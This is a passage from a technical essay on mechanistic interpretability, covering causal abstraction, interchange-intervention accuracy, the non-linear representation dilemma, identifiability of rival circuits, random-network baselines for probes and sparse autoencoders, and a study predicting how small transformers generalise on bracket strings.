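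Account 2 is false of the network whatever map she tries. The inputs $(1,2,3)$ and $(2,1,3)$ both produce the activations $(0,6)$, but $b+c$ is 5 for the first and 4 for the second. Account 2 therefore predicts different outputs depending on which input she uses as the source. The network receives the same activations from either source, so it must give the same output.

### Leaving out detail

Account 1 omits $h_1$, $h_2$ and the factor of 2, but these omissions don't make it false. It would be false if it included the claim that one neuron holds $a+b$. Geiger and colleagues prove that every alignment between models can be broken down into three operations that discard detail: dropping variables, merging several variables into one, and merging several values of a variable into one. Merging values can even improve an explanation. In an example they take from the philosopher Stephen Yablo,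 a bird has learned to peck at anything red. Explaining a peck by saying that the target was crimson is more detailed but more misleading, since the bird would have pecked at scarlet too.

A simplified causal account can leave out details needed to predict the effect of an intervention. Geiger and colleagues describe a network that finds the larger of two positive numbers $x$ and $y$. It computes $\max(0,x-y)$, $\max(0,y-x)$ and $x+y$, adds them up and halves the result. For $(5,3)$ this is $\tfrac12(2+0+8)=5$. They simplify it to an account in which the network first determines which number is larger and then outputs that number. They present this account as a successful abstraction, and it is right about every ordinary run, but it fails when values are copied between runs. If the first two values from a run on $(5,3)$ are copied into a run on $(3,5)$, the account implies that the network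 will treat its first number as the larger and output 3. The network computes $\tfrac12(2+0+8)$ again and returns 5. An account that includes the gap between the numbers, which the network carries forward, predicts this output correctly.

Omissions differ from idealisations in the same way. When the engineer says that refusals come from one head alone, she is idealising, because she rules out other causes that she knows exist. The account "This head carries information about danger, which makes refusal more likely" omits those causes but is consistent with them. By the strict definition, even this second account would need to be completed before it could predict every reply, and nobody expects to complete it for a large model.

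### What 90 per cent accuracy means

Researchers therefore usually settle for approximate abstraction and measure it by interchange-intervention accuracy, the proportion of swaps after which the network and the account give the same output. For $n$ pairs of a base input $b_k$ and a source input $s_k$,

$$\text{IIA} = \frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[N(b_k\leftarrow s_k)=A(b_k\leftarrow s_k)\big].$$

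Here $N(b_k\leftarrow s_k)$ is the network's output on the base input after the swap, $A(b_k\leftarrow s_k)$ is the account's output after the matching swap, and the bracket is 1 if the two outputs agree and 0 otherwise. Millière and Buckner treat a score of 100 per cent as exact abstraction and a lower score as abstraction to that degree. They think inexact abstraction can still be faithful enough for a genuine explanation.

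As with the engineer's test questions, an account that scores 90 per cent on randomly drawn swaps will probably score about the same on further swaps of that kind. She can't conclude that nine tenths of the account's claims are true, or that each new prediction has a nine in ten chance of being right. Suppose the adding network takes digits from 0 to 9, and its internal value for $a+b$ can't go above 14. Of the 100 possible pairs of digits, 10 add up to 15 or more. If sources are drawn evenly from these pairs, Account 1 is 90 per cent accurate overall, but it is always right when the source's sum is 14 or less and always wrong when it is larger.

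A revised account that includes the cap would score 100 per cent. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) consider whether the more accurate account is always the better explanation. With the simple account, an engineer can explain the network's wrong total by saying that it misrepresents 9 + 8 as 14. Under the revised account, the network does exactly what the account describes, so the engineer can't attribute the error to a misrepresentation. They suggest that the simpler account may also be a better guide to new cases. That seems right if the cap is an accident that more training would remove, but somebody about to use the network on large digits needs to know about the cap above all.

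The score also depends on which swaps the engineer tries. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) points out that the theory doesn't specify this. Suppose that 90 per cent of her test questions are harmless, that the model refuses exactly the dangerous ones, and that she pairs questions at random. Two questions match in danger with probability

$$0.9^2+0.1^2=0.82.$$

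For those pairs, her account predicts that the swap will change nothing. Swapping the output of an unused component also changes nothing, so an account built around one would score 82 per cent. A score of 90 per cent is therefore not very impressive. She would learn more from a separate score for the swaps that her account predicts will change the reply.

An average also doesn't show the worst case. Geiger and colleagues' general definition lets the researcher choose how to measure and summarise disagreement, and they mention an earlier version that uses the largest disagreement over all interventions. That maximum would often be more relevant than the average for a monitor that has to catch rare dangerous conversations.

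### Any algorithm, almost any network

Anyone can work out the adding network's alignment map by hand, but for larger networks researchers usually train the map. In distributed alignment search, a program gradually adjusts a rotation of a layer's activations so that swaps along the new axes produce the account's answers as often as possible. But the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map to be a rotation, or to be simple in any other way.

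Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if researchers allow every reversible map. They proved that any algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of any network that meets five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as strings of text can.
- No layer loses information, so different inputs always produce different activations.
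- At every layer, there are activations that would lead to each possible output.
- The network has room to give each variable of the algorithm a neuron of its own, in the right order, with a neuron to spare in every layer.
- The network solves the task, so it agrees with the algorithm whenever nobody intervenes.

The proof relies on being free to build a map that works like an enormous lookup table. Because a layer's activations identify the input, the map can keep track of both the value copied from the source and everything that matters about the base. For each combination, it can then select activations that happen to lead to the algorithm's answer. The theorem doesn't apply to the two-neuron adder because the adder breaks the second assumption. It loses the difference between $(1,2,3)$ and $(2,1,3)$, and that loss made it possible to refute account 2.

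The theorem shows only that such maps exist, so Sutter and colleagues tried to learn them. In one experiment, small networks learned to judge almost perfectly whether two pairs of objects were of the same kind, either both matched or both mismatched. When the maps were limited to rotations, the account on which a network compares each pair separately fitted the early layers well but the third layer much worse, which seemed to show where the network makes these comparisons. That difference disappeared with a flexible non-linear map, which made the account fit every layer nearly perfectly.

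They then applied their most complex maps to networks with random weights and reached an accuracy above 80 per cent. These networks could not do the task, so the maps must have learned to do much of it. The same happened with Pythia, a family of open language models. Given "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", a competent model continues with "Juana". One account of how it does this includes a variable for the order of the names. Non-linear maps matched this account almost perfectly to Pythia models with random weights, at every size tested. The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, so these experiments go further than the theorem does.

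A claim that a network implements an algorithm is therefore incomplete until the researcher specifies which maps she allows. If she allows all maps, the claim has almost no content.

### Restricting the map

The usual reply is to allow only linear maps, and often only rotations. Geiger, Harding and Icard argue that later layers can easily read information that is encoded linearly, so a linear map is more likely to pick out something the network itself uses. They list successes with linear maps in arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall and several other tasks. Sutter and colleagues' own results offer some support. As the 410-million-parameter Pythia model learned to identify the right name, the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in step with its performance, whereas the most flexible maps scored near 100 per cent from the start. A test of what a network does should give different results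 before and after the network learns to do it, and here only the simpler maps did.

Sutter and colleagues were inclined to draw the same conclusion but said they couldn't justify it formally. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that they too can learn part of the task. Sutter and colleagues advise using linear maps when there is reason to think the features are linear, but there isn't always such a reason. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe small recurrent networks that store a sequence by giving each position its own order of magnitude. They knew of no pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable non-linearly, but if one exists, a researcher who allows only linear maps could reject a true account of that model.

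Linear maps can also make false accounts pass. A different adder could have three hidden neurons that copy $a$, $b$ and $c$, and an output that adds all three in one step. It never computes $a+b$ or $b+c$ along the way, but both accounts pass. With an axis that points equally along the first two neurons, the swap from before turns $(1,2,3)$ into $(4,5,3)$, with a total of 12. With an axis that points equally along the last two, it produces $(1,\,5.5,\,6.5)$, with a total of 13. Both axes work for every pair of inputs, and a rotation can produce either one.

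Perhaps these are just two harmless ways of describing one addition. Account 3, on which the network first forms $a-c$ and then adds $b$ and $2c$, is harder to see as harmless. It gives correct totals, and for the same swap it predicts $(4-7)+2+6=5$. A rotation can't make it pass, because moving along the axis that measures $a-c$ raises $a$ by as much as it lowers $c$, which leaves the total unchanged, but a general linear map can. If we describe the layer by $a-c$, $b$ and $c$, set the first to $-3$ and keep the others at 2 and 3, then $a$ becomes 0 and the total is 5, as account 3 predicts, although the network never uses $a-c$.

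Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, found that a similar construction works in language models. A linear map can join a direction that distinguishes inputs to an unrelated direction that changes the output, and the pair then behaves under swaps like one meaningful feature. They prove that such maps exist when the activations separate cleanly enough, and that a version for rotations exists under stricter conditions. They demonstrated this with a rule English doesn't have, in which a masculine subject takes a singular verb and a feminine subject takes a plural one, as in "The woman next to the counter are". No competent model follows this rule, but the team learned a linear map for a Pythia model under which swapping the supposed gender feature strongly shifted the verb.

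Nobody would have proposed that account, so it could do little harm. The paper's other case is more worrying because researchers had seriously proposed the account it tests. They suggested that Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, might keep a variable for whether to carry a one when it adds two-digit numbers. If so, copying "no carry" from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find such a variable, but a slightly more flexible map, a rotation followed by a linear adjustment of two coordinates, found one that did well in these swap tests. If the model were using this variable to carry, removing those two dimensions from the layer should have made it get many sums wrong. Its accuracy fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, compared with an average of 99.12 per cent after removing two random dimensions. The paper acknowledges that this test isn't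 conclusive, since other components sometimes make up for a missing one, but the swaps alone had given no reason to doubt the variable.

### Accounts that hold for new inputs

Geiger, Harding and Icard respond to the theorem differently. They are willing to accept that a network implements every algorithm that some map can match to it. Anyone who has the map can control the network as the algorithm predicts, one variable at a time, and on a purely interventionist view that control is enough. They object only that some of these matches don't explain much.

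Geiger, Harding and Icard give the example of a circuit for the two-pairs task that computes the final answer in a single step. Under a complicated enough translation, it implements the account on which each pair is compared separately. Many people would feel that it doesn't *really* work that way. Geiger, Harding and Icard attribute this feeling to our expectation that a good explanation will help with cases we haven't seen. A child who has learned to compare two shapes, compare two faces and then compare the results should cope when arrows replace the faces, if she can tell up from down. If she fails, we conclude that she had learned something narrower. Researchers have nearly always tested a network on only a small sample of inputs, and they want to know what it will do on others, or after more training.

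Sutter and colleagues found evidence that some learned maps fail to meet this demand. The maps had low accuracy when the test sentences contained names absent from the training data. They did generalise to new examples of the familiar kind, so an ordinary held-out test set would not have revealed this failure. The new inputs have to differ from the training data in some way that the account treats as irrelevant, such as a change of names.

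Geiger, Harding and Icard report that Sutter and colleagues found the strange maps very hard to learn in practice. That is true of only one of the three accounts tested on the two-pairs network, the one that says the network first copies its first input. Even the flexible maps stayed near 50 per cent for that account. Because the finding doesn't hold for the other two, an engineer can't assume that her search won't find a false account.

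If some map makes almost any account true of a network, then an account's being true in this sense doesn't show that the network takes the steps described when nobody is intervening. A reader who wants a literally true explanation also needs evidence that the chosen activations carry out those steps in ordinary runs. She can look for it by removing the activations, as in the addition experiment, or by running the same search on a random network.

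### When two accounts are the same

When two research teams describe one network with different maps and features, it helps to check whether their accounts conflict before asking which is right. Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, consider accounts in which each concept occupies a block of several features, as often happens when a sparse autoencoder splits a concept. They ask how much the features can change before an account built on the blocks stops working.

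Their theorem shows that every account built on the blocks survives any reversible change inside a block and any reshuffling of the features, as long as we keep track of which features belong to which block. Any other change breaks at least one account. For example, suppose we replace the first of two bits with a new bit that records whether the two differ, and leave the second as it was. "Set the first bit to 0" then becomes "copy the second bit into the new one", which no longer sets anything to a fixed value. Recovering the old first bit also requires both the new bit and the second bit.

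Two autoencoders can differ in every individual feature and still support the same interventions on whole blocks. In a small synthetic experiment, Zaghw and colleagues transferred interventions from one learned representation to another and approximately preserved their effects. The theorem is about preserving an account, so a false account remains false even after a perfect translation.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) defines two interpretations as equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. It also defines a graded version. Each interpretation has a set of possible implementations, and the distance between two interpretations is the furthest that any member of either set lies from the nearest member of the other. Accounts 1 and 2 are not equivalent, even though the three-neuron adder passes the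 tests for both, because the two-neuron adder implements only account 1.

Nobody can list every implementation, so Sun and Toneva estimate equivalence by sampling. They make variants of each model by altering parts that play no role in the task, and then compare activations. The score is near 1 if a model's activations resemble those of its own variants no more than those of the other model, and 0 if the two models can always be told apart. They tested this on 600 small transformers built to detect whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. The transformers used six known methods, four that sort the list and two that count. Models that shared a method scored high. Pairs that used different sorting methods averaged 0.43, and pairs of a sorting model and a counting model averaged 0.01, although nearly all the models' answers were the same.

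On the task of choosing the right name, Pythia models scored much higher with one another than with OpenAI's older GPT-2 models, where the average score was 0.13. This agrees with earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families. High scores within a family could be useful in practice, because an engineer might study a model with 160 million parameters and apply what she learns to one with 2.8 billion. She can't learn the shared method from the score, so she still has to find an account that is true of the smaller model. She also has to decide which alignment maps to allow, because Sun and Toneva define an implementation relative to a class of maps.

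## When incompatible accounts fit the same network

Two incompatible accounts of the three-neuron adder's intermediate steps pass the swap tests, so those tests can't show which account is right. Statisticians call this a failure of identifiability. A statistical model is identifiable if different values of its parameters always imply different distributions of data, so that enough data would let someone work out the values. Similarly, an account of a network is identifiable if the evidence rules out all the other accounts allowed. If it doesn't, more evidence of the same kind won't help. An engineer who doubles her sample of questions will know each account's score more precisely, but two accounts that give the same answers will still have the same score.

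*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) attributes the problem to underspecification and overdetermination. Underspecification means that the researcher allows more accounts than she can tell apart with her evidence. If every dangerous question in the engineer's sample is also about crime, then "this feature stands for danger" and "this feature stands for crime" predict the same refusals. Overdetermination means that the network contains several causes, each sufficient for the same effect. For example, a chat model might have two heads that can each produce a refusal alone. The paper recommends addressing underspecification by allowing fewer kinds of account, and overdetermination by testing the network further, usually through more targeted interventions.

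### Two routes from input to output

The paper's worked example of overdetermination is a network with one input $X$, which is either 0 or 1. Two internal components, $A$ and $B$, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is 1:

$$A = X, \qquad B = X, \qquad Y = A \lor B.$$

The output therefore always equals the input. The four candidate circuits for this behaviour are the empty circuit, $\{A\}$, $\{B\}$ and $\{A,B\}$.

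The standard test of a circuit, called faithfulness, is to ablate everything outside the circuit and check whether the behaviour survives. Testing $\{A\}$ means setting $B$ to 0. The output is then $A$, which equals $X$, so the circuit passes. $\{B\}$ passes for the same reason, and $\{A,B\}$ passes because there is nothing to ablate. Only the empty circuit fails, since it outputs 0 even when the input is 1. The three passing circuits give incompatible accounts of the mechanism, because $\{A\}$ implies that $B$ plays no part and $\{B\}$ implies that $A$ plays none.

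Researchers often prefer the smallest circuit that works. Here this preference rules out $\{A,B\}$, the only circuit that includes both routes, and leaves a tie between $\{A\}$ and $\{B\}$. Nothing can break the tie fairly, because exchanging $A$ and $B$ leaves the network exactly as it was. The paper proves that no preference that treats the two components alike can select a single circuit. Starting from prior probabilities doesn't help either. Both circuits predict the recorded behaviour equally well, so by Bayes' rule

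$$\frac{P(\{A\} \mid \text{data})}{P(\{B\} \mid \text{data})} = \frac{P(\{A\})}{P(\{B\})},$$

and the researcher ends with whatever preference she began with. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *Evaluating explanations*, propose judging explanations by a broader range of virtues, which they draw from four perspectives in the philosophy of science. A broader range may well narrow the field in other cases, but $\{A\}$ and $\{B\}$ are mirror images and have the same virtues.

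She has to set one component at a time to make progress. The table gives the output for $X=0$, then for $X=1$.

| Intervention | Network | Circuit {A} | Circuit {B} | Circuit {A, B} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Set A to 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Set A to 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Set B to 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Set B to 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

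Circuit $\{A\}$ leaves out $B$, so it implies that setting $B$ to 1 will change nothing, but in the network this switches the output on. The circuit also implies that setting $A$ to 0 will switch the output off, but in the network $B$ keeps it on. Only $\{A,B\}$ matches the network in every row. Setting $A$ to 1 means copying its value from a run on the input 1, so an ordinary interchange intervention is enough to distinguish these candidates.

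A researcher who removed components only one at a time might make the opposite mistake and conclude that neither $A$ nor $B$ matters, because setting either one alone to 0 leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, warns that counterfactual methods can miss causes when several are each sufficient on their own. The model still refused 30 per cent of the time after the engineer ablated the ninth-layer head, and this result may understate the head's effect for the same reason.

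### Choosing the questions first

*The Dead Salmons* goes on to propose a general way of stating what an explanation is supposed to do. It treats an explanation as a surrogate, a simpler model that answers questions in place of the network. The researcher has to make three choices: a distribution $\mu$ over the questions she wants answered, a class $\mathcal E$ of admissible explanations, and a measure $D$ of how wrong an answer is. Let $N$ be the network together with the inputs under study, $q(N)$ the true answer to a question $q$, and $S_e(q)$ the answer that explanation $e$ gives. The risk of the explanation is its average error:

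$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q\sim\mu}\big[D\big(q(N),\,S_e(q)\big)\big].$$

The best explanation in the class is the one with the lowest risk. The task is identifiable if only one explanation has that risk, apart from differences the researcher decided in advance to ignore.

Suppose the five rows of the table are equally likely, the input is 0 as often as 1, and each wrong output counts as an error of 1. Circuits $\{A\}$ and $\{B\}$ are each wrong in two of the ten cases, so each has a risk of 0.2. The empty circuit has a risk of 0.7, and $\{A,B\}$ has a risk of 0. If the researcher asks only about ordinary runs of the same network, $\{A\}$, $\{B\}$ and $\{A,B\}$ all have a risk of 0.

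Several familiar scores are versions of this formula. For example, interchange-intervention accuracy equals $1-L_\mu$ when every swap is equally likely and each wrong prediction counts as 1. The general version makes the choice of questions explicit. As long as at least one admissible account answers every question correctly, removing questions can increase the number of perfect accounts but never reduce it. So an engineer who restricts her account to a smaller set of questions makes its answers safer, but doesn't make the account easier to identify.

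She could make it identifiable by shortening the list of candidates. If she considered only $\{A\}$ and the empty circuit, $\{A\}$ would be the unique winner of the faithfulness test, with no errors, but only because she had left out its rivals. *The Dead Salmons* acknowledges that its framework can't prevent this, and asks researchers to report the restriction so that readers can treat it as an assumption. Once the three choices are fixed, the paper treats finding the best explanation as an objective problem. Two engineers who ask different questions can then reach different explanations of the same network without either making a mistake.

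### How many rivals there are

The number of rival circuits grows quickly with redundancy. If a network has $k$ components that copy the input, and any one of them can switch on the output, then every circuit that includes at least one of them passes the faithfulness test. That makes $2^k-1$ circuits. When $k$ is 10, there are 1,023, and ten of them tie for the smallest.

Even a single circuit can have more than one interpretation. Suppose a small network outputs "yes" when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Its first hidden neuron is 1 only for the input $(1,0)$, its second is 1 only for $(0,1)$, and the network outputs "yes" if their sum is above one half. The last step could be interpreted as checking whether at least one hidden neuron is on, or whether exactly one is. Both interpretations predict the same output for all four inputs, because the hidden neurons are never on together. Copying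 the first neuron's value from a run on $(1,0)$ into a run on $(0,1)$ turns both neurons on. The sum is then 2 and the network outputs "yes", which shows that the second interpretation is false, because it predicts "no".

Researchers can't search every algorithm in every part of a large network, so some find a circuit first and then interpret it, while others start with a candidate algorithm and look for activations that implement it. Méloux and colleagues (2025) tried both strategies on networks small enough to examine exhaustively. *The Dead Salmons* reports that they found multiple incompatible explanations with each strategy, even for networks with random weights. It also reports that many incompatible circuits remained after they selected for both faithfulness and small size.

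It is unclear how far this result extends to language models, where an exhaustive search is impossible. Language models do have redundancy. *The Dead Salmons* mentions the "hydra effect", in which researchers ablate a component that seemed important and other pathways make up for the loss. But a large number of rival accounts can make the problem look worse than it is. Two accounts of the same neuron may differ only in whether they call a high activation "yes" or "no", and anyone who knows which convention each uses can translate one into the other.

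### Comparing a trained network with a random one

The paper's title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain whose signals seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. The analysis made many comparisons without correcting for their number, so some appeared statistically significant by chance.

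A network with random weights, like those to which Sutter and colleagues applied their maps, can play the part of the salmon because it has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons* turns the comparison into a statistical test. The researcher applies her method to the trained network and to $B$ random ones, and calculates

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks that score at least as well}}{B+1}.$$

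A small $p$ means that random networks rarely match the trained one. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible $p$ is 1/21 (about 0.048), just below the usual 0.05 threshold. Shi and colleagues (2024) had already added hypothesis tests to the usual measures of circuits, and the paper credits them with the closest earlier version of the procedure.

The paper applies the test to probes, which are simple models trained to read a property from a network's activations. In the first experiment, probes used the activations of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Probes on every layer did far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomly reinitialised copies of BERT, although the later layers showed a clear upward trend. In the second experiment, probes identified parts of speech, such as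 nouns and verbs, and only those on the middle layers did better than probes on the random networks.

The other layers can still contain information about parts of speech. BERT's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token before the first layer, already contain much of it, and it survives passing through random layers. Comparing the probe's results with those from random networks shows how much the trained layers added, whereas a comparison with guessing credits the layers with everything the probe can read.

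The third experiment shows the same distinction in numbers. It used probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activations that their names produced in a Pythia model with 160 million parameters. Probes on the embeddings alone accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation in location. This fell to about 38 per cent after the embeddings had passed through random layers. Probes on the trained layers did slightly better than those on the embeddings, and by the end of the network the gap between trained and random layers was about 25 standard deviations. So the trained layers added some spatial information to what was in the embeddings, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest. Someone who only wants a city's rough location could read it from the embeddings without settling what the layers do.

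Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison for sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. They sampled 100 features from each autoencoder and had a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, write an explanation of each one. They then showed Llama passages with certain words marked, and it had to judge from the explanation whether the feature was active on those words.

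Explanations of features from random models often scored about as well as those from trained models, though the gap was wider for the smallest models. As a control, Heap and colleagues replaced each word's embedding with fresh random noise every time the word appeared. Scores then fell almost to chance, which suggests that the test was not simply too easy.

Random networks seem to do so well because many of their features are simple. A network with random weights still responds consistently to the same token, so an autoencoder can find a feature that is active only for "the", and a language model can easily describe it. Heap and colleagues checked this by using entropy to measure how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. Entropy is 0 for a feature active on a single token and 3 bits for one spread evenly over eight. In trained models it rose from layer to layer,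 which suggests increasingly abstract features. In random models it tended to be lower and did not rise across layers.

Heap and colleagues don't conclude that autoencoders fail to find learned features in trained models. They suggest that an autoencoder might describe even a random network faithfully, since the network preserves the structure of its input. The label "active on the word *the*" can be true of a feature in a random network. A high score supports that label but doesn't show that training produced the feature or that the network uses it.

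Comparison with random networks also has a more basic limit, which *The Dead Salmons* recognises when it calls the test a low bar. The test can show that an explanation doesn't depend on training, but it gives no basis for choosing between two explanations that both depend on what the network learned, such as $\{A\}$ and $\{B\}$.

### Different features from the same data

Sparse autoencoders can also produce rival accounts of the same network, because their own training starts from random weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same model and the same text, changing only the random seed. For an MLP in Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary of about 131,000 features, different seeds had only 30 per cent of their features in common. Features also differed between seeds in several layers of three language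 models, with two datasets and several autoencoder designs. Autoencoders that minimised the sum of feature strengths, like the one described at the start, shared more features across seeds than a newer kind that keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features.

Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations rather than a complete, universal list of the features the model uses. Their result is strong evidence that the dictionaries are incomplete, but weaker evidence that the features aren't real. Suppose that a network had $M$ real features and that each autoencoder found a random selection of 131,000 of them. The expected overlap would be $131{,}000/M$, which is 30 per cent if $M$ is about 437,000. Every feature in both dictionaries would then be real, even though neither dictionary was complete. Autoencoders probably don't select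 features so evenly, but the calculation shows that we can't tell from low overlap alone whether two dictionaries contradict each other.

Other experiments give more reason to doubt a literal reading. Leask and colleagues (2025), as described in Lin and Liu's *Position* (2026), compared autoencoders of different sizes trained on the same model. About a third of the features in a larger dictionary were absent from a smaller one, perhaps again because the smaller one was incomplete. But features from the larger dictionary could also be broken down into combinations of features from the smaller one, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that each feature is a basic unit of the network's computation.

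An engineer can still use a dictionary despite this. Barez and colleagues note that a candidate feature may be only one of many internal representations of a concept, so two dictionaries could contain different danger features that both help predict refusals. Zaghw and colleagues showed that an account built on whole blocks of features may even hold when the dictionary changes. The engineer should be more careful with claims that depend on one particular feature, such as the claim that it is the model's only feature for danger. Training a second autoencoder with a different seed would be an easy way to test such a claim.

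### Assumptions that papers leave out

A causal claim can be justified even when the experiment alone doesn't identify the mechanism, if the researcher has good reason to make further assumptions. Lin and Liu list several that common methods need. A circuit found by patching is the whole mechanism only if it includes every causal pathway and the patch doesn't activate a normally dormant one. The claim that $\{A\}$ is the mechanism in the A-or-B network depends on such an assumption, which is false. Claims about an autoencoder's features may require that its dictionary matches the network's own features, that those features can't be divided further, and that none are missing.

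Lin and Liu examined ten papers on circuits, autoencoders, causal abstraction and probes to see how often researchers state such assumptions. None devoted a section to them, six discussed them in part, and four did not state them. Five papers used a score, such as faithfulness, to support a causal claim without separating the score from the assumptions the claim required, and three more did so in part. The other two, which clearly made the distinction, were critiques of existing methods.

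Lin and Liu chose these papers deliberately, and one person coded them, so the counts can't show how common the practice is across the field. They extended the audit to 30 papers with two coders, and again reported no dedicated section in any of them. But these coders read only titles, abstracts and basic publication details, which were unlikely to reveal a section in the main text. The coders also disagreed considerably about what counted as partial disclosure. Between 19 and 26 of the 30 papers substituted a score for a statement of assumptions, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements about the use of scores.

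The finding about the ten papers is more useful for identifying a problem than for estimating how common it is. The researchers may have had excellent reasons to think that no other pathway mattered, but unless they give those reasons, a reader can't tell whether the experiment ruled out rival explanations or the researchers didn't consider them. Lin and Liu propose that anyone making a causal claim should list its assumptions, test at least one, and explain what would follow if they were wrong. A researcher who presents an explanation as a useful tool could avoid much of this work by making a more modest claim.

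### When the choice between rivals matters

If two accounts both yield correct answers to every question in a query class, a person who only wants those answers can use either. For example, someone who only wants to predict the output of the A-or-B network from its input can use $\{A\}$, even though $\{A\}$ is false.

Accounts that are only nearly perfect can disagree, but not very often. If each gives the wrong answer to a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the questions, then

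$$P(\text{the two accounts disagree}) \le 2\varepsilon,$$

because whenever they disagree at least one of them must be wrong. Two accounts that are each 95 per cent accurate therefore agree on at least 90 per cent of questions. As with any average, the remaining 10 per cent could still include every attempt to obtain instructions for a burglary.

Accounts that agree within the query class can disagree outside it. For the inputs 0 and 1, "the network copies its input" and "the network squares its input" are equally accurate, but for the input 2, the first predicts 2 and the second predicts 4. *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, a forum post, raises a problem of this sort for causal abstraction. An account can count as a valid abstraction over one range of inputs and make wrong predictions when the range is extended. The post rejects the reply that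 the account was good enough for the original range, because the purpose of studying a mechanism is to predict unobserved behaviour. This objection is fair to anyone who claims to have found the mechanism, but it doesn't apply to someone who claims only to predict the network's outputs for 0 and 1.

The difference is especially important when scientists hope to learn about the world from a network. Suppose a biologist trains a network to predict from microscope images which tumours will spread, then looks for the features it uses. She may find several sets of features that explain the network's predictions equally well, and several ways to interpret each set. She could choose between them if she already knew what makes tumours spread, but then she would have little need of the network. To be cautious, she should use such features only as instruments for making predictions or deciding which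 experiment to do next, not as evidence that the corresponding properties of tumours exist.

A realist can accept all of this and reply that the biologist should do more experiments. One account may still be right even if one set of questions can't identify it. In the A-or-B network, one account was right, and setting single components revealed which. *The Dead Salmons* does not argue against realism, and calls identifiability "the empirical precondition for realist claims". It also points out that interpretability researchers are better placed than most scientists to meet that precondition, because they have full access to the network.

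How well richer interventions can distinguish rival accounts depends on the network. Suppose that three components copy the input and the output follows the majority. Setting any one of them to 0 or 1 never changes the output, because the other two still form a majority. Single-component interventions therefore can't rule out an account on which all three are irrelevant and the output copies the input by some other route. Setting two components to 1 can, because the output is then 1 whatever the input. In a network with 1,000 components, there are 499,500 pairs to try and more than 166 million groups of three. *The Dead Salmons* acknowledges that when redundant pathways operate only in certain contexts, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the rival accounts. And if researchers allow very flexible alignment maps, interchange interventions may not distinguish them at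 all, as Sutter and colleagues showed.

An engineer can often avoid most of this search by starting from the rival accounts she takes seriously. To test "danger" against "crime", she could ask about climbing a cliff without a rope, which is dangerous but legal, and about copying a rented film, which is illegal but harmless. If her shop's customers never ask about either, and she doesn't plan to use the account for anything else, she doesn't need to choose between the two.

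## Predicting behaviour from an account that does not describe the cause

Two networks can agree on every familiar input and disagree on unfamiliar ones. Researchers can sometimes predict what each will do without knowing what causes its answers. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) used a pattern inside small transformers to predict how the networks would behave on new inputs, although in some of them the pattern worked against the predicted behaviour.

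### Two rules for brackets

Li and colleagues trained 270 small transformers to label strings of brackets true or false, using strings for which two different rules give the same label. By the counting rule, a string is true if it has as many closing brackets as opening ones. By the nesting rule, the brackets must also pair up, so that none closes before its partner has opened. If $o(j)$ and $c(j)$ are the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first $j$ of $n$, the rules are

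$$\text{counting: } o(n)=c(n), \qquad \text{nesting: } o(n)=c(n) \text{ and } o(j)\ge c(j) \text{ for every } j.$$

| String | Counting rule | Nesting rule | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(()())` | true | true | training |
| `()))` | false | false | training |
| `())(` | true | false | test only |

The 270 networks differed in their number of layers, heads per layer, starting weights, order of training data and weight decay (a penalty on large weights). The counting rule and the nesting rule both label every training string correctly, and all the networks reached at least 99 per cent accuracy on new strings of the same kinds. Li and colleagues then tested them on 1,000 strings like `())(`, where the rules disagree. On these strings, 66 networks followed the counting rule every time and 28 followed the nesting rule at least 90 per cent of the time.

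Another 18 networks, all with one layer and no weight decay, classified a string as true if it began with an opening bracket. They can't have relied on that rule for familiar strings, because it would have mislabelled about a quarter of them. So a network can use a different method when the inputs change.

### A sign in the attention heads

Li and colleagues examined a network's attention heads on familiar strings only, to forecast which rule it would follow. The network produces its label at an end-of-string marker, from which each head distributes its attention over the brackets. In `()))` the running balance of opening minus closing brackets is 1, 0, −1, −2, so the third and fourth brackets violate the nesting rule. Counting alone does not obviously require locating where the balance is negative. Li and colleagues called a head hierarchical if its attention cleanly separated the violating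 brackets from the rest in at least 80 per cent of the strings that contained both.

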